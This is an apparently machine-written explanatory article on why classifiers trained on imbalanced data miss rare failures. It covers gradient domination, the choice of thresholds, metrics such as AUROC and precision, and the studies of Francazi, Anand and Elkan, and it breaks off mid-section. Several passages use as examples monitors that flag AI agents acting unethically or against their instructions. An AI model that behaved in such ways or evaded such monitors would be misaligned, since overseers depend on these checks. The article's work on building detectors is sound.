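# Gradient domination by common classes when training classifiers to detect rare failures

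## How a detector of rare failures is trained and judged

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes. Engineers use classifiers to detect failures such as a fraudulent card payment, a machine part about to break or an AI system acting against its instructions. Such failures are rare, so nearly all the training examples show normal cases. Training consists of many small corrections to the classifier, each computed from its errors. Early in training, the normal examples contribute far more in total to these corrections than the failures do. This is called gradient domination, because the common class's gradient is so much larger than the rare class's that each update follows it, regardless of its effect on the rare class. Gradient domination is one explanation of why a detector with excellent average scores can still miss the failures it was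 built to catch, though researchers disagree about how much it explains.

### Two classes of very unequal size

The rare class consists of the failures that a detector should find, and the common class consists of the normal cases that make up nearly all the data. Much of the literature calls them the minority and majority classes, or the positive and negative classes. Prevalence is the share of cases that are failures, and the imbalance ratio is the number of common-class examples for each rare-class example. If a truck maker has 60,000 service records and 1,000 of them come from trucks with a certain fault, the prevalence is 1.7% and the imbalance ratio is 59. Many tasks are far more imbalanced. Google's *Datasets*, a teaching text on machine learning, gives a prevalence of less than 0.1% for fraud among card transactions and less than 0.01% for a rare virus among patients.

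In AI safety, a detector of rare failures is typically a monitor that reads transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, and flags those that show misconduct. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cybersecurity incidents involving its models. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about. That is about 120 million transcripts per known incident, though this is not an exact prevalence because one incident can span several transcripts.

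The prevalence of failures can differ widely between training data and use, because developers choose what goes into the training set. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can foresee an AI agent's unethical action from its earlier steps, pairs each unethical sequence of steps with an ethical one, which makes the prevalence 50%. For a realistic setting, *PreAct-Bench* assumes 8%, based on the share of malicious queries among user queries, and acknowledges that this is only a proxy for how often models themselves misbehave.

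### From a score to a training step

For each case, the classifier computes a score z, called the logit, which is the logarithm of the predicted odds of failure. The predicted probability of failure is therefore p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 means a probability of one half, and a logit of −6.9 means about one in a thousand. The detector flags a case when its logit exceeds a threshold. The natural default is 0, but developers can set the threshold to any value after training without changing the classifier.

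Training needs a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p for a failure and −ln(1 − p) for a normal case. If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.001 to a case that turns out normal, the loss is about 0.001. If the case turns out to be a failure, the loss is 6.9. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each adjustable weight in the classifier, and a gradient step changes all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

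new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The total loss is a sum over examples, so its gradient is too, and the terms can be grouped by class. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, write the loss as f = f⁽⁰⁾ + f⁽¹⁾, where each part is the sum of one class's losses divided by n, the total number of examples. The gradient then splits into the per-class gradients ∇f⁽⁰⁾ and ∇f⁽¹⁾. Because both sums are divided by n rather than by the size of each class, the class with more examples contributes a larger gradient even if the average example of either class is equally wrong.

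For a single example, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is p − 1 for a failure and p for a normal case, where p is the predicted probability of failure. Suppose a new classifier assigns p = 0.5 to everything, and the training set holds 99,900 normal cases and 100 failures. The normal cases push the offset, the weight that adds the same constant to every logit, down by a total of 99,900 × 0.5 = 49,950, while the failures push it up by 100 × 0.5 = 50. The ratio is 999, which is exactly the imbalance ratio. For the other weights, the pushes also depend on the inputs, so their ratio need not equal the imbalance ratio, but Francazi and colleagues find that in the initial phase of training the ratio of the lengths of the two per-class gradients is proportional to it. An update that follows the common class's gradient harms the rare class only where the directions of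 the two gradients conflict.

The offset stops changing when the classifier assigns p = 0.001 to every case, because the total gradients from the two classes are then opposite and equal in size, at 99.9 each. By that point the classifier has learned how rare failures are but nothing about what they look like. Google similarly says that a model has to learn both what each class looks like and how common it is, and that standard training mixes these two tasks.

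Developers usually train with stochastic gradient descent, which computes the gradient for each step on a small random batch rather than the whole training set. If 0.1% of examples are failures and each batch has 100 examples, about nine batches in ten contain no failures, and the steps taken on those batches come from the common class alone.

Optimization theory uses a similar phrase for a property that has nothing to do with classes. A function is "gradient dominated" if its gradient is large wherever the function is well above its minimum f*. The best-known version is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, ½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*) for some positive constant μ and all x. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) explain in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* that this inequality is enough to prove that gradient descent converges quickly, even on some functions that are not convex. The two senses are easy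 to confuse because Francazi and colleagues use "gradient-dominated functions" in the optimization sense in their paper analysing class imbalance.

### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags, and one minus recall is the miss rate. The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures. Recall and the false positive rate are each computed within one class, so they do not change with prevalence as long as the mix of cases within each class stays the same. Precision depends heavily on prevalence because flagged cases come from both classes.

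Consider 100,000 cases with 100 failures, and a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 90 failures. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 normal cases, which makes 999 false alarms. Of its 1,089 flags only 90 are right, a precision of about 8%. In general:

odds that a flag is right = odds of failure before the flag × (recall / false positive rate)

A flag from this detector is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds by 90, but the odds started at 1 to 999. Psychologists call neglecting that starting point the base-rate fallacy. The starting odds also matter when the imbalance is much milder. *PreAct-Bench* gives the example of 100 queries, 8 of them malicious, and a detector that classifies 90% of each class correctly. The detector flags about 7 malicious queries and about 9 harmless ones, so fewer than half of its flags are right.

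The same 100,000 cases show what a lower false positive rate buys at constant recall:

| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | 99.90% |
| 90% recall, 1% false positive rate | 90 | 999 | 8% | 98.99% |
| 90% recall, 0.1% false positive rate | 90 | 100 | 47% | 99.89% |
| 90% recall, 0.01% false positive rate | 90 | 10 | 90% | 99.98% |

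### Why accuracy and AUROC are poor guides

Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is a poor measure here. A detector that flags nothing reaches 99.9% and beats two of the three working detectors in the table. *Large-Scale Detection of Non-Technical Losses in Imbalanced Data Sets* (2016), on finding electricity that customers use without paying for it, gives an example with 990 normal cases and 10 positive ones, where always predicting "normal" scores 0.99. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and one minus the false positive rate, only partly fixes this problem. The detector with 8% precision still has a balanced accuracy of 94.5%. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a report on a competition to detect early tumours of the oesophagus, warns that a small false positive rate can still produce a prohibitive number of false alarms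 at real prevalence.

The problem with AUROC takes longer to explain. AUROC is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. Both rates rise from 0 to 1 along the curve. AUROC equals the probability that a random failure scores higher than a random normal case, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking.

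AUROC averages over all false positive rates, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a low one. For example, one hypothetical detector scores 80% of failures above every normal case and scatters the other 20% at random among the normal cases. A second scores every failure just below the top tenth of normal cases. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the first catches 80 of 100 failures and the second catches none. The second has to flag the entire top tenth of normal cases, 9,990 of them, before it catches any failures.

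*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with real detectors, attacks that guess whether a given record was in a model's training data. One simple attack, which guesses "yes" when the model's loss on the record is low, reached a balanced accuracy of 60% against an image classifier. But it identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and did no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%. Carlini and colleagues point out that AUROC averages over all false positive rates, and that more than half of the score comes from rates above 50%, at which nobody would run such an attack. They recommend reporting recall at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

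Another common complaint in the literature is that imbalance itself inflates AUROC. *Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision* (2026) calls AUROC "overly optimistic" under extreme imbalance, because the large number of normal cases keeps the false positive rate low even when there are many false alarms. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for medical image analysis, gives a simulated low-prevalence task with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of only 0.32. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) rejects the complaint, arguing that AUROC has the same probabilistic meaning at any prevalence and that one should measure recall if recall is what matters. This seems right. An AUROC of 0.95 accurately describes ranking, and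 the mistake is to read it as a measure of how many flags will be right. Average precision doesn't fully solve the problem because, like AUROC, it averages over thresholds that nobody will use.

How low the fixed false positive rate should be depends on the prevalence of failures. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) argues that even a small false positive rate puts no limit on the share of false alarms among the flags, and favors limiting that share directly. If the prevalence is known, one limit can be converted into the other at a given recall. For example, at 90% recall and 0.1% prevalence, half the flags are correct when the false positive rate is about 0.09%. Carlini and colleagues use false positive rates because the prevalence is often unknown. Both approaches need a large test set. With 1,000 normal test cases, a false positive rate of 0.1% means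 a single false alarm, and with ten test failures, each one changes recall by ten percentage points.

A detector is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 2% of the cases to which it assigns a 2% probability of failure are failures. Adding 3 to every logit of a calibrated detector ruins its calibration and changes which cases exceed a given threshold. The ranking doesn't change, so AUROC and the recall at any chosen false positive rate stay the same. A detector can therefore rank cases very well and still flag almost nothing at the default threshold.

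### What severity adds

So far every error has counted the same, but when failures are severe, a miss costs far more than a false alarm. Suppose that an unnecessary workshop check costs 10 and a missed truck fault, with the breakdown that may follow, costs 500. On the 100,000 cases above, the detector with a 1% false positive rate costs 10 × 500 + 999 × 10 = 14,990, while flagging nothing costs 50,000. If both errors cost 10, the detector costs 10,090 and flagging nothing costs only 1,000. Accuracy also counts both errors equally, which is why it misleads here. Plain cross-entropy doesn't account for the difference in costs either, so it has to be included by weighting the loss or choosing the threshold.

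In some tasks, though, false positives do significant harm. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built monitors for requests to misuse Google's Gemini models in cyberattacks. Their monitors are probes, small classifiers trained on the internal activations of a larger model. To set the threshold, they minimised a weighted sum of error rates and gave the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic. Harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble common and valuable ones from people who defend computer systems, so a monitor that fires too often gets in the way of many legitimate users. The relative weight of false positives and misses has to depend on the task, including how many flags someone can review.

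### Why detectors miss failures

There are three main views of what goes wrong when a detector misses rare failures. The first is that the common class dominates the gradient, so training neglects the rare class. Its supporters favour class weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a factor set by its class, resampling, which changes how often each class appears in training, or an optimizer that evens out the per-class gradients. The second is that the classifier ranks cases well enough but the threshold is wrong, so developers should move the threshold and leave training alone. The third is that there are too few failures to learn from. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) starts from this worry in AI monitoring, where aligned behaviour is abundant and there may be only a handful of misaligned examples. Those who hold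 this view want more examples of failure or, if none are available, a one-class method, which learns from normal cases alone and flags whatever lies far from them.

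## The case that the common class's gradient drowns out the rare one

On the first view, detectors miss failures because normal cases determine almost all of each early training step. These steps lower the total loss quickly but make the classifier worse at recognising failures, and that ability then takes a long time to recover.

### Predictions fall to the base rate first

When there are 9,900 normal cases and 100 failures and every prediction equals p, the normal cases pull the offset (also called the bias term) down by 0.99p, averaged over all 10,000 examples, and the failures pull it up by 0.01(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the pulls are 0.495 and 0.005, a ratio of 99, so the predictions fall until both pulls equal 0.0099 at p = 0.01. The gap closes mainly because the common class's pull shrinks fifty-fold, while the rare class's pull roughly doubles.

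By then the average loss has dropped 92%, from 0.69 to 0.056. The average loss on normal cases has fallen from 0.69 to 0.01, but on failures it has risen from 0.69 to 4.6. At the default threshold, the classifier now catches no failures.

The other weights matter more, because only they can tell failures from normal cases. Suppose the classifier is linear, so that its logit is the offset plus a weighted sum of the input features. Write μ₀ for the average input among normal cases and μ₁ for the average input among failures. As long as every prediction equals p, the gradient on the feature weights is

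0.99p μ₀ − 0.01(1 − p) μ₁

At p = 0.5 this is 0.495μ₀ − 0.005μ₁, which points almost exactly along μ₀. A step against it lowers the score of anything that resembles the average normal case, including any failures that do. If the offset alone brings the predictions down to 0.01, the gradient becomes 0.0099(μ₀ − μ₁). It now points along the difference between the classes, which is what a detector needs to learn. But it is weak. With equal numbers of each class, the gradient would be 0.25(μ₀ − μ₁) from the start, about 25 times as long. Imbalance therefore costs time twice, once while the predictions fall to the base rate and again while the classifier learns from a faint signal. (Some optimizers rescale their steps and may recover part of the second cost.)

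Networks with many layers also go through this phase. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of network and found that the outputs first moved towards the constant that gives the lowest loss when the input is ignored. For a failure detector, that constant is the proportion of failures in the training data. At this stage the outputs hardly differed between inputs, and only later did they begin to depend on the input.

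They explained this exactly for deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. Such a network learns the relation between inputs and labels as a sum of separate patterns, and it learns strong patterns faster than weak ones. An offset works like an extra input that equals 1 for every example. Under certain symmetry conditions on the data, the pattern that links this shared input to the average label is the strongest, so the network learns it first, even if the offset starts at zero. An offset in the last layer changes soonest because its gradient does not depend on the small initial weights elsewhere.

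Leaving out the offsets doesn't prevent this phase on ordinary data. Rubruck and colleagues trained image networks without offsets on handwritten digits, and the outputs still drifted to the constant. The drift disappeared only when they placed each digit class in its own region of a larger image, so that images from different classes had nothing in common. Normal cases and failures usually have much in common, so a detector should show the drift with or without offsets.

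They also tested class imbalance, using two digit classes, one twice as common as the other. Networks moved towards the constant under both squared error and cross-entropy. The experiment supports the claim that networks learn the base rate first, but a 2:1 imbalance is very mild compared with failure detection, and the result doesn't show how long a detector trained at 99:1 would stay near the constant. The base rate is the best answer available to a classifier that has learned nothing else, so whether learning it first does harm depends on how the next training steps affect the rare class.

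### Opposed gradients of unequal length

Anand, Mehrotra and colleagues described this problem in *An Improved Algorithm for Neural Network Classification of Imbalanced Training Sets*, a 1991 technical report that became a journal paper in 1993. When they trained networks on classes of unequal size, the error on the larger class fell within a few steps, while the error on the smaller class rose sharply at the first step and then fell very slowly. They traced this to the direction and length of the per-class gradients at the start of training.

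A network with one hidden layer, sigmoid units and positive inputs shows why the directions conflict. A sigmoid unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, so all the inputs and unit outputs are positive. The change that one example makes to a given weight is then the example's error (its target minus the network's output) multiplied by positive numbers and by weights that are the same for all examples. The error is positive for every failure and negative for every normal case, so every failure moves a given weight in the opposite direction to every normal case. The angle between the two per-class gradients must therefore be greater than 90°.

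The two classes' gradients also differ in length. Anand and colleagues showed by approximation that, with random initial weights, the expected length of each class's gradient is proportional to the number of examples in the class. With 600 normal cases and 25 failures, the common class's gradient is about 24 times as long as the rare class's, and the sum of the two is nearly equal to it. A training step based on this sum lowers the loss on the common class but raises it on the rare one.

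This proof covers only the first step, and it requires positive inputs and a single hidden layer. Anand and colleagues pointed out that any set of inputs can be shifted to be positive, and their experiments with more hidden layers gave the same result. Many developers now centre their inputs on zero instead, so the proof doesn't cover their networks as a whole. The argument still holds for the last layer wherever the units that feed it never output negative numbers, as with the popular ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero.

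Their remedy was to step in the direction that bisects the angle between the downhill directions of the two classes. This direction is downhill for both unless the two are exactly opposite. In the better of two versions, they gave the step the same length that the ordinary gradient would have had at that point, so the gain came from the direction of the steps. They compared it with ordinary training on three small tasks, with five runs each from matched starting weights:

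| Task | Failures / normal cases | Steps, ordinary | Steps, bisecting | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a grid | 25 / 600 | 19,532–43,755 | 116–869 | 22–377 times |
| Vowel sounds | 45 / 450 | 1,910–2,340 | 100–383 | 6–21 times |
| Iris flowers | 50 / 100 | 1,390–1,500 | 163–466 | 3–9 times |

The speedup was largest on the most imbalanced task. In one run on the grid, the bisecting step cut training from 43,755 steps to 116. On the vowel task, the extra computation added only 2.2 milliseconds to the about 4 seconds each step already took. The table shows only how fast the networks fitted their training examples, which ordinary training also managed eventually. Anand and colleagues did not test the networks on new cases.

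They also tried to speed up ordinary training by raising the learning rate. The grid run that took 43,755 steps at a rate of 0.01 took 18,318 at 0.02 and 5,416 at 0.055, but 12,588 at 0.07. Even at 0.055, ordinary training took 47 times as many steps as the bisecting method.

The reason why higher rates eventually hurt lies in the loss. Anand and colleagues trained with squared error on a sigmoid output. In that setup the correction from one example is proportional to

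(t − z) × z(1 − z)

where t is the target and z is the output. If a failure has t = 1 and the network outputs z = 0.01, the correction is only 0.0098, because the factor z(1 − z) is close to zero. A confident miss thus produces almost no correction. In the grid task the target for failures was 0.9. After the first step at the lowest learning rate, the squared error on failures corresponded to an output of about 0.2. At the highest rate it corresponded to an output of about 0.00002, where learning from failures almost stops.

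Cross-entropy removes this part of the problem. Its correction is t − z, which is 0.99 for the same confident miss, about 100 times as large. The more confidently the classifier misses a failure, the larger the correction. We can therefore infer little about a modern detector trained with cross-entropy from the figure of 43,755 steps. But the two classes' gradients still conflict in direction and differ in length, so the error on the rare class still rises early in training.

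### When a step makes the rare class worse

Francazi and colleagues worked out exactly when this rise occurs. Write g₀ for the gradient of the common class, g₁ for that of the rare class, and η for the learning rate. An ordinary step changes the weights by −η(g₀ + g₁). If the step is small, the change in the rare class's loss f⁽¹⁾ is the dot product of this step with g₁:

change in f⁽¹⁾ ≈ −η g₁ · (g₀ + g₁) = −η (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₀‖ ‖g₁‖ cos α)

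Here ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient and α is the angle between g₀ and g₁. Let C = ‖g₀‖ / ‖g₁‖, the number of times by which the common class's gradient is longer. Taking out the factor ‖g₁‖² gives

change in f⁽¹⁾ ≈ −η ‖g₁‖² (1 + C cos α)

So the rare class's loss falls only if 1 + C cos α > 0. If the gradients agree in direction, cos α is positive and imbalance does no harm. If they conflict, cos α is negative and C multiplies the damage. The table gives the largest angle at which a small step still helps the rare class:

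| C | Rare class's loss falls if the angle is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 180° |
| 7 | 98.2° |
| 60 | 91.0° |
| 99 | 90.6° |
| 999 | 90.06° |

For the common class, the condition uses the inverse ratio and becomes 1 + (cos α) / C > 0, which always holds when C is greater than 1. Small steps can therefore harm only the class with the shorter gradient.

The condition is consistent with the older result. In the network of Anand and colleagues, the angle at the first step is greater than 90°, and at 24:1 the rare class benefits only if the angle is below 92.4°. The offset in the worked example is an extreme case because the two pulls on it are exactly opposite, so 1 + C cos α is 1 − 99 = −98. For the linear classifier above, the conflict is strongest when μ₀ and μ₁ point in similar directions, so early training most hurts the detection of failures that look much like normal cases.

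Real training steps have a finite size and the loss surface curves, which makes matters worse for the rare class. The step size that the proof allows has 1 + C² in its denominator, so a larger ratio requires smaller steps. Francazi and colleagues also used a simple quadratic loss to show that the condition can't be dropped in general, even for convex losses. This worst-case result means that ordinary gradient descent can't guarantee progress on both classes, but only experiments can show how often the rare class's loss actually increases.

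In their experiments, accuracy on the rare class consistently fell early in training while accuracy on the common class rose. They call this the *minority initial drop*. During the drop, the network classifies the rare class worse than chance.

### Normalising each class's gradient

If unequal length causes the drop, making the lengths equal should prevent it. Francazi and colleagues tested this with a per-class normalised update, which divides each class's gradient by its own length before adding the two:

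new weights = old weights − η (g₀ / ‖g₀‖ + g₁ / ‖g₁‖)

The step points in the same direction as the bisecting step of 1991, but its length now depends on the angle. If the gradients agree, the two unit vectors add up to a step of length 2η, and if they are almost opposite, they nearly cancel. Repeating the calculation above for this update gives

change in f⁽¹⁾ ≈ −η ‖g₁‖ (1 + cos α)

The ratio C no longer matters, so small steps now lower the loss of both classes whenever the angle between their gradients is less than 180°, no matter how rare the failures are. Francazi and colleagues proved that the gradients of both classes then shrink at the same guaranteed rate. Guaranteeing that training reaches the best possible solution takes further assumptions about the shape of the loss.

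In their most imbalanced two-class experiment, they grouped the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, into animals and vehicles. The training set had 30,000 animals and 500 vehicles, a ratio of 60:1, and the test set had 600 of each. They trained a small convolutional network with cross-entropy and computed each gradient on the full training set.

Under ordinary gradient descent, recall rose to 100% on animals and fell to zero on vehicles within the first pass through the data. After about 200 passes, the network had still not begun to learn vehicles, while the network trained with normalised gradients had already beaten the best result that ordinary descent would reach in 3,500 passes. Test recall averaged over the two classes reached 70% after about 2,200 steps with ordinary descent and after 122 steps with normalisation. It peaked at 73.3% with ordinary descent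 and 87.6% with normalisation. If the ordinary network recognised nearly every animal at its peak, it caught slightly less than half of the vehicles.

This is the clearest evidence that the per-class gradients cause the early neglect of the rare class. The data, loss and network were the same in both conditions, and changing how the two gradients combine removed the drop.

The final gap of 14 points is harder to interpret. Ordinary descent took 2,200 of its 3,500 steps to reach 70%, so it may still have been improving when training stopped. Both figures also use the default threshold, so they don't show whether the network ranks images poorly or ranks them well but scores vehicles too low. At a milder imbalance of 7:1, with trucks as the common class and cars as the rare one, domination mainly slowed training. Normalisation cut the time to 70% recall from 272 steps to 17 but raised the best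 recall only from 80.4% to 82.8%.

After normalisation, a classifier's outputs should not be expected to match the real frequency of failures. In the worked example, the two classes' gradients on the offset are opposite and, once normalised, equally strong, so they cancel immediately. The predictions stay at 0.5 and never reach 1%, so a classifier with only an offset would never learn how rare failures are. A full network has other weights to adjust, but class size doesn't affect those updates either.

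The proof guarantees steady progress only if the steps are small enough. In some runs, Francazi and colleagues got the best results from learning rates so high that the per-class losses went up and down. Developers who want fast training may have to accept some fluctuation in these losses.

### Why small batches need equal numbers of each class

Normalisation alone failed with the small random batches of stochastic gradient descent. Francazi and colleagues put at least one example of each class in every batch and scaled the two per-class gradients to equal length, but on the 7:1 task with trucks and cars, the minority initial drop came back and was still severe.

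The cause is "directional noise." The average gradient of a few examples points in a somewhat different direction from the average over the whole class, and the deviation is larger when there are fewer examples. Scaling a gradient to length 1 corrects its length but not its direction.

Some geometry shows how much this matters. Suppose that the gradient of a single example differs from its class average by a perpendicular vector s times as long as that average. Averaging n independent examples reduces the deviation to s/√n. After scaling to length 1, the part of the gradient that points in the right direction has length

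1 / √(1 + s²/n) ≈ 1 − s²/(2n)

The approximation holds when s²/n is small, and it has the same form as Francazi and colleagues' expression. The lost part, s²/(2n), is inversely proportional to the number of examples of that class in the batch, so the rare class, with 60 times fewer examples, loses 60 times as much.

In a batch of 120 animals and 2 vehicles, with s equal to 10 for both classes, the exact formula gives a useful length of 0.74 for the animals and 0.14 for the vehicles. The rest of the vehicles' unit vector points in directions that change from batch to batch and cancel out over time. Normalisation has reduced the ratio of useful lengths from 60 to about 5, but the condition for progress on the rare class still fails whenever the angle between the gradients exceeds about 101°.

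Francazi and colleagues tested this explanation by correcting for the noise. Every five steps, they computed the full gradient of each class and measured how much of the batch gradient pointed along it. When they scaled up the rare class's gradient so that both classes made equal progress along their full gradients, the drop disappeared. This is a good test because it directly adjusts the proposed cause. It isn't a practical method, since each step took about 4 seconds instead of 0.2.

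Another remedy, which takes less compute, is to fill every batch with equal numbers of examples from each class. With 61 animals and 61 vehicles, the useful length in the example above is 0.62 for both, so the directional noise affects them equally. The unscaled gradients also start at similar lengths, because each is a sum over the same number of examples. Class-balanced batches therefore address both problems, and in the experiments they prevented the drop every time. Large batches would also reduce the noise, because each would contain many examples of even the rare class.

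The results for animals and vehicles at 60:1 were as follows. Training lasted 3,500 steps on the full data and 80,000 steps with small batches:

| Training method | Steps to 70% average recall | Best average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full data, ordinary | 2,200 | 73.3% |
| Full data, normalised | 122 | 87.6% |
| Small batches, ordinary | 1,540 | 81% |
| Small batches, class-balanced | 11 | 89.3% |
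| Small batches, class-balanced and normalised | 5 | 94.2% |

Ordinary training with small batches stayed 8 points behind class-balanced batches even after 80,000 steps, so stopping too early is less likely to explain the whole gap, although the problem with the default threshold remains. Adding normalisation to balanced batches helped in five of the six combinations of network and dataset that Francazi and colleagues tried, and slightly hurt in the sixth, which had 100 classes.

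A drawback of balanced batches is that each of the 500 vehicles has to appear 60 times in every pass through the data to match the 30,000 animals. This repetition has effects besides preventing the drop.

### Gradient lengths matter more than class counts

Francazi and colleagues qualify the view that their work supports. Training depends on C, the ratio of the gradient lengths, and the imbalance ratio matters only through its effect on C. The two ratios are roughly proportional at the start of training but not later. In the worked example, the imbalance ratio stays at 99 throughout, while the ratio of the two classes' pulls on the offset falls from 99 to 1.

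A class weight based on counts multiplies the loss of each failure by 99 throughout training. That is about right at the start, but it may be far too much or too little once C has changed. The per-class normalised update avoids this problem by recalculating its correction at every step.

Factors other than class size can make one class's gradient longer. If one class is harder to learn, its examples keep producing large errors after the other class's errors have shrunk, and Francazi and colleagues expect this to have much the same effect as imbalance. If so, one class could dominate even when failures and normal cases are equally numerous. A large class may also have a shorter gradient than its size suggests if its examples' gradients point in different directions and partly cancel. A developer who suspects gradient domination should therefore measure the lengths of the two gradients and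 the angle between them during training, rather than rely on class counts alone.

The weakest point of this view is that domination tends to fade without any intervention, because the common class's gradient shrinks as the classifier gets better at recognising normal cases. If it fades early enough, the finished detector might be unaffected. Supporters therefore need to explain why early neglect of the rare class would do lasting damage, and Francazi and colleagues discuss two reasons.

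Ye, Zhan and Chao argued in 2021 that the initial drop itself leads to overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. A second argument concerns where training can stop. Ordinary gradient descent stops where the two per-class gradients cancel. At 60:1, unless both gradients are zero, this requires the average failure to push 60 times as hard as the average normal case. The offset in the worked example stops at such a point, with a push of 0.99 from each failure and 0.01 from each normal case, even though the classifier is still badly wrong about every failure.

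The normalised update can stop wherever the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, whatever their lengths, so class size does not determine where it stops. This plausibly explains the higher recall in the experiments, but only if some error remains when training ends. A network large enough to fit every training example can bring both gradients close to zero, and then the argument is no reason to expect the common class to keep its advantage.

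## The case that the decision threshold is at fault

A second explanation, from statistics, is that the training worked and the mistake is flagging only cases whose predicted probability of failure is above 0.5. A classifier trained on data in their natural proportions should give almost every case a low probability of failure, because almost every case is normal.

Provost (2000) made this argument in *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets 101* to researchers who treated imbalance as a flaw in learning algorithms. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if the goal is accuracy and failures are as common in use as they were in training. Failure detection almost always violates one of these conditions, so using a standard classifier without adjusting its threshold "may well be a critical mistake." Provost complained that many researchers claimed to solve the problem by resampling without checking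 whether a different threshold would have been enough.

### Why correct probabilities rarely reach 0.5

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a case has a 50% probability of being a failure only if its features are 999 times as common among failures as among normal cases. If they are 100 times as common, even a perfect model would output only about 9%, and the default threshold of 50% would miss the failure.

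Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, worked out the effect for classes that follow bell curves of the same shape. The cut that minimises the number of errors moves towards the failures in proportion to the logarithm of the imbalance ratio. Suppose that a detector measures one quantity and that the averages of the two classes lie three standard deviations apart. Without the adjustment that Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué make for the number of features, the formula gives:

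| Prevalence | Recall at the 0.5 cut | False positive rate at the 0.5 cut | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 6.7% | 75% |
| 1% | 49% | 0.12% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 21% | 0.007% | 75% |

The failures are equally easy to distinguish from normal cases in every row, so recall at the default threshold falls only because the threshold moves.

Their experiments on genetic data are less clear. The recall of logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, fell from 75–80% on balanced data to nearly zero at 20:1, and in one test at 100:1 it detected no rare cases. But they created the imbalance by removing rare examples. With 400 training cases, a ratio of 100:1 leaves at most about four rare ones, so the shortage of rare examples may explain the drop as much as the threshold does.

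The threshold may also account for some of the gap in recall that Francazi and colleagues found between ordinary and normalised training at 60:1. On their balanced test set, a network that had learned the training proportions perfectly would have given vehicles odds 60 times too low, and the threshold needed to correct for this would have been 1/61, or 1.6%. The threshold can't explain the first phase of training, though, because no threshold separates vehicles from animals while the network gives nearly the same output for every image.

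### Setting the threshold by cost

If 0.5 is wrong, the costs of the two errors determine what should replace it. Let p be the probability that a case is a failure. Leaving the case alone has an expected cost of p × (miss cost), and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (false-alarm cost). Flagging is cheaper when p exceeds

threshold = false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the decision threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, which corresponds to a logit of −6.9. Among cases right at this threshold, there are 1,000 false alarms for each failure caught, and together those false alarms are as bad as missing the failure.

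A low threshold isn't enough to make a good detector. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are failures and a classifier has learned only this base rate. It assigns every case a probability of 0.001, just above the threshold of 1/1,001, so it flags everything. The total penalty is 99,900 units, slightly less than the 100,000 units for flagging nothing, but flagging every case doesn't help anyone find the failures. The threshold only turns the classifier's ranking of cases into decisions, and the classifier has to learn that ranking in training.

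*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general formula that also covers the costs of correct decisions. In the truck example, a workshop check costs 10 whether or not it finds a fault, and a missed fault costs 500. Catching a fault therefore saves 490, and the threshold is 10 / (10 + 490) = 2%.

The threshold can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a payment of x dollars loses x if it is fraudulent and earns 0.02x if it is legitimate. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, but a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%.

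*Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* points out that people often don't know the exact costs of errors. If a miss might cost anywhere from 100 to 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold could range from 1% down to 0.01%. Developers who revise their estimate can at least move the threshold without retraining the classifier.

The formula also needs correct probabilities. Naive Bayes classifiers treat the features as independent within each class, so they tend to produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although they usually rank cases correctly. Elkan recommended finding the threshold for these classifiers by experiment. A developer can do this by trying many thresholds on labelled cases kept out of training and choosing the one with the lowest total cost.

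### What a class weight does to the probabilities

Class weighting looks like a different remedy, but in a model that can represent the true probabilities it does the same thing as moving the threshold. Consider all cases with the same features, a share p of which are failures. If the loss on each failure counts w times, the average loss when the classifier reports q is

−w p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

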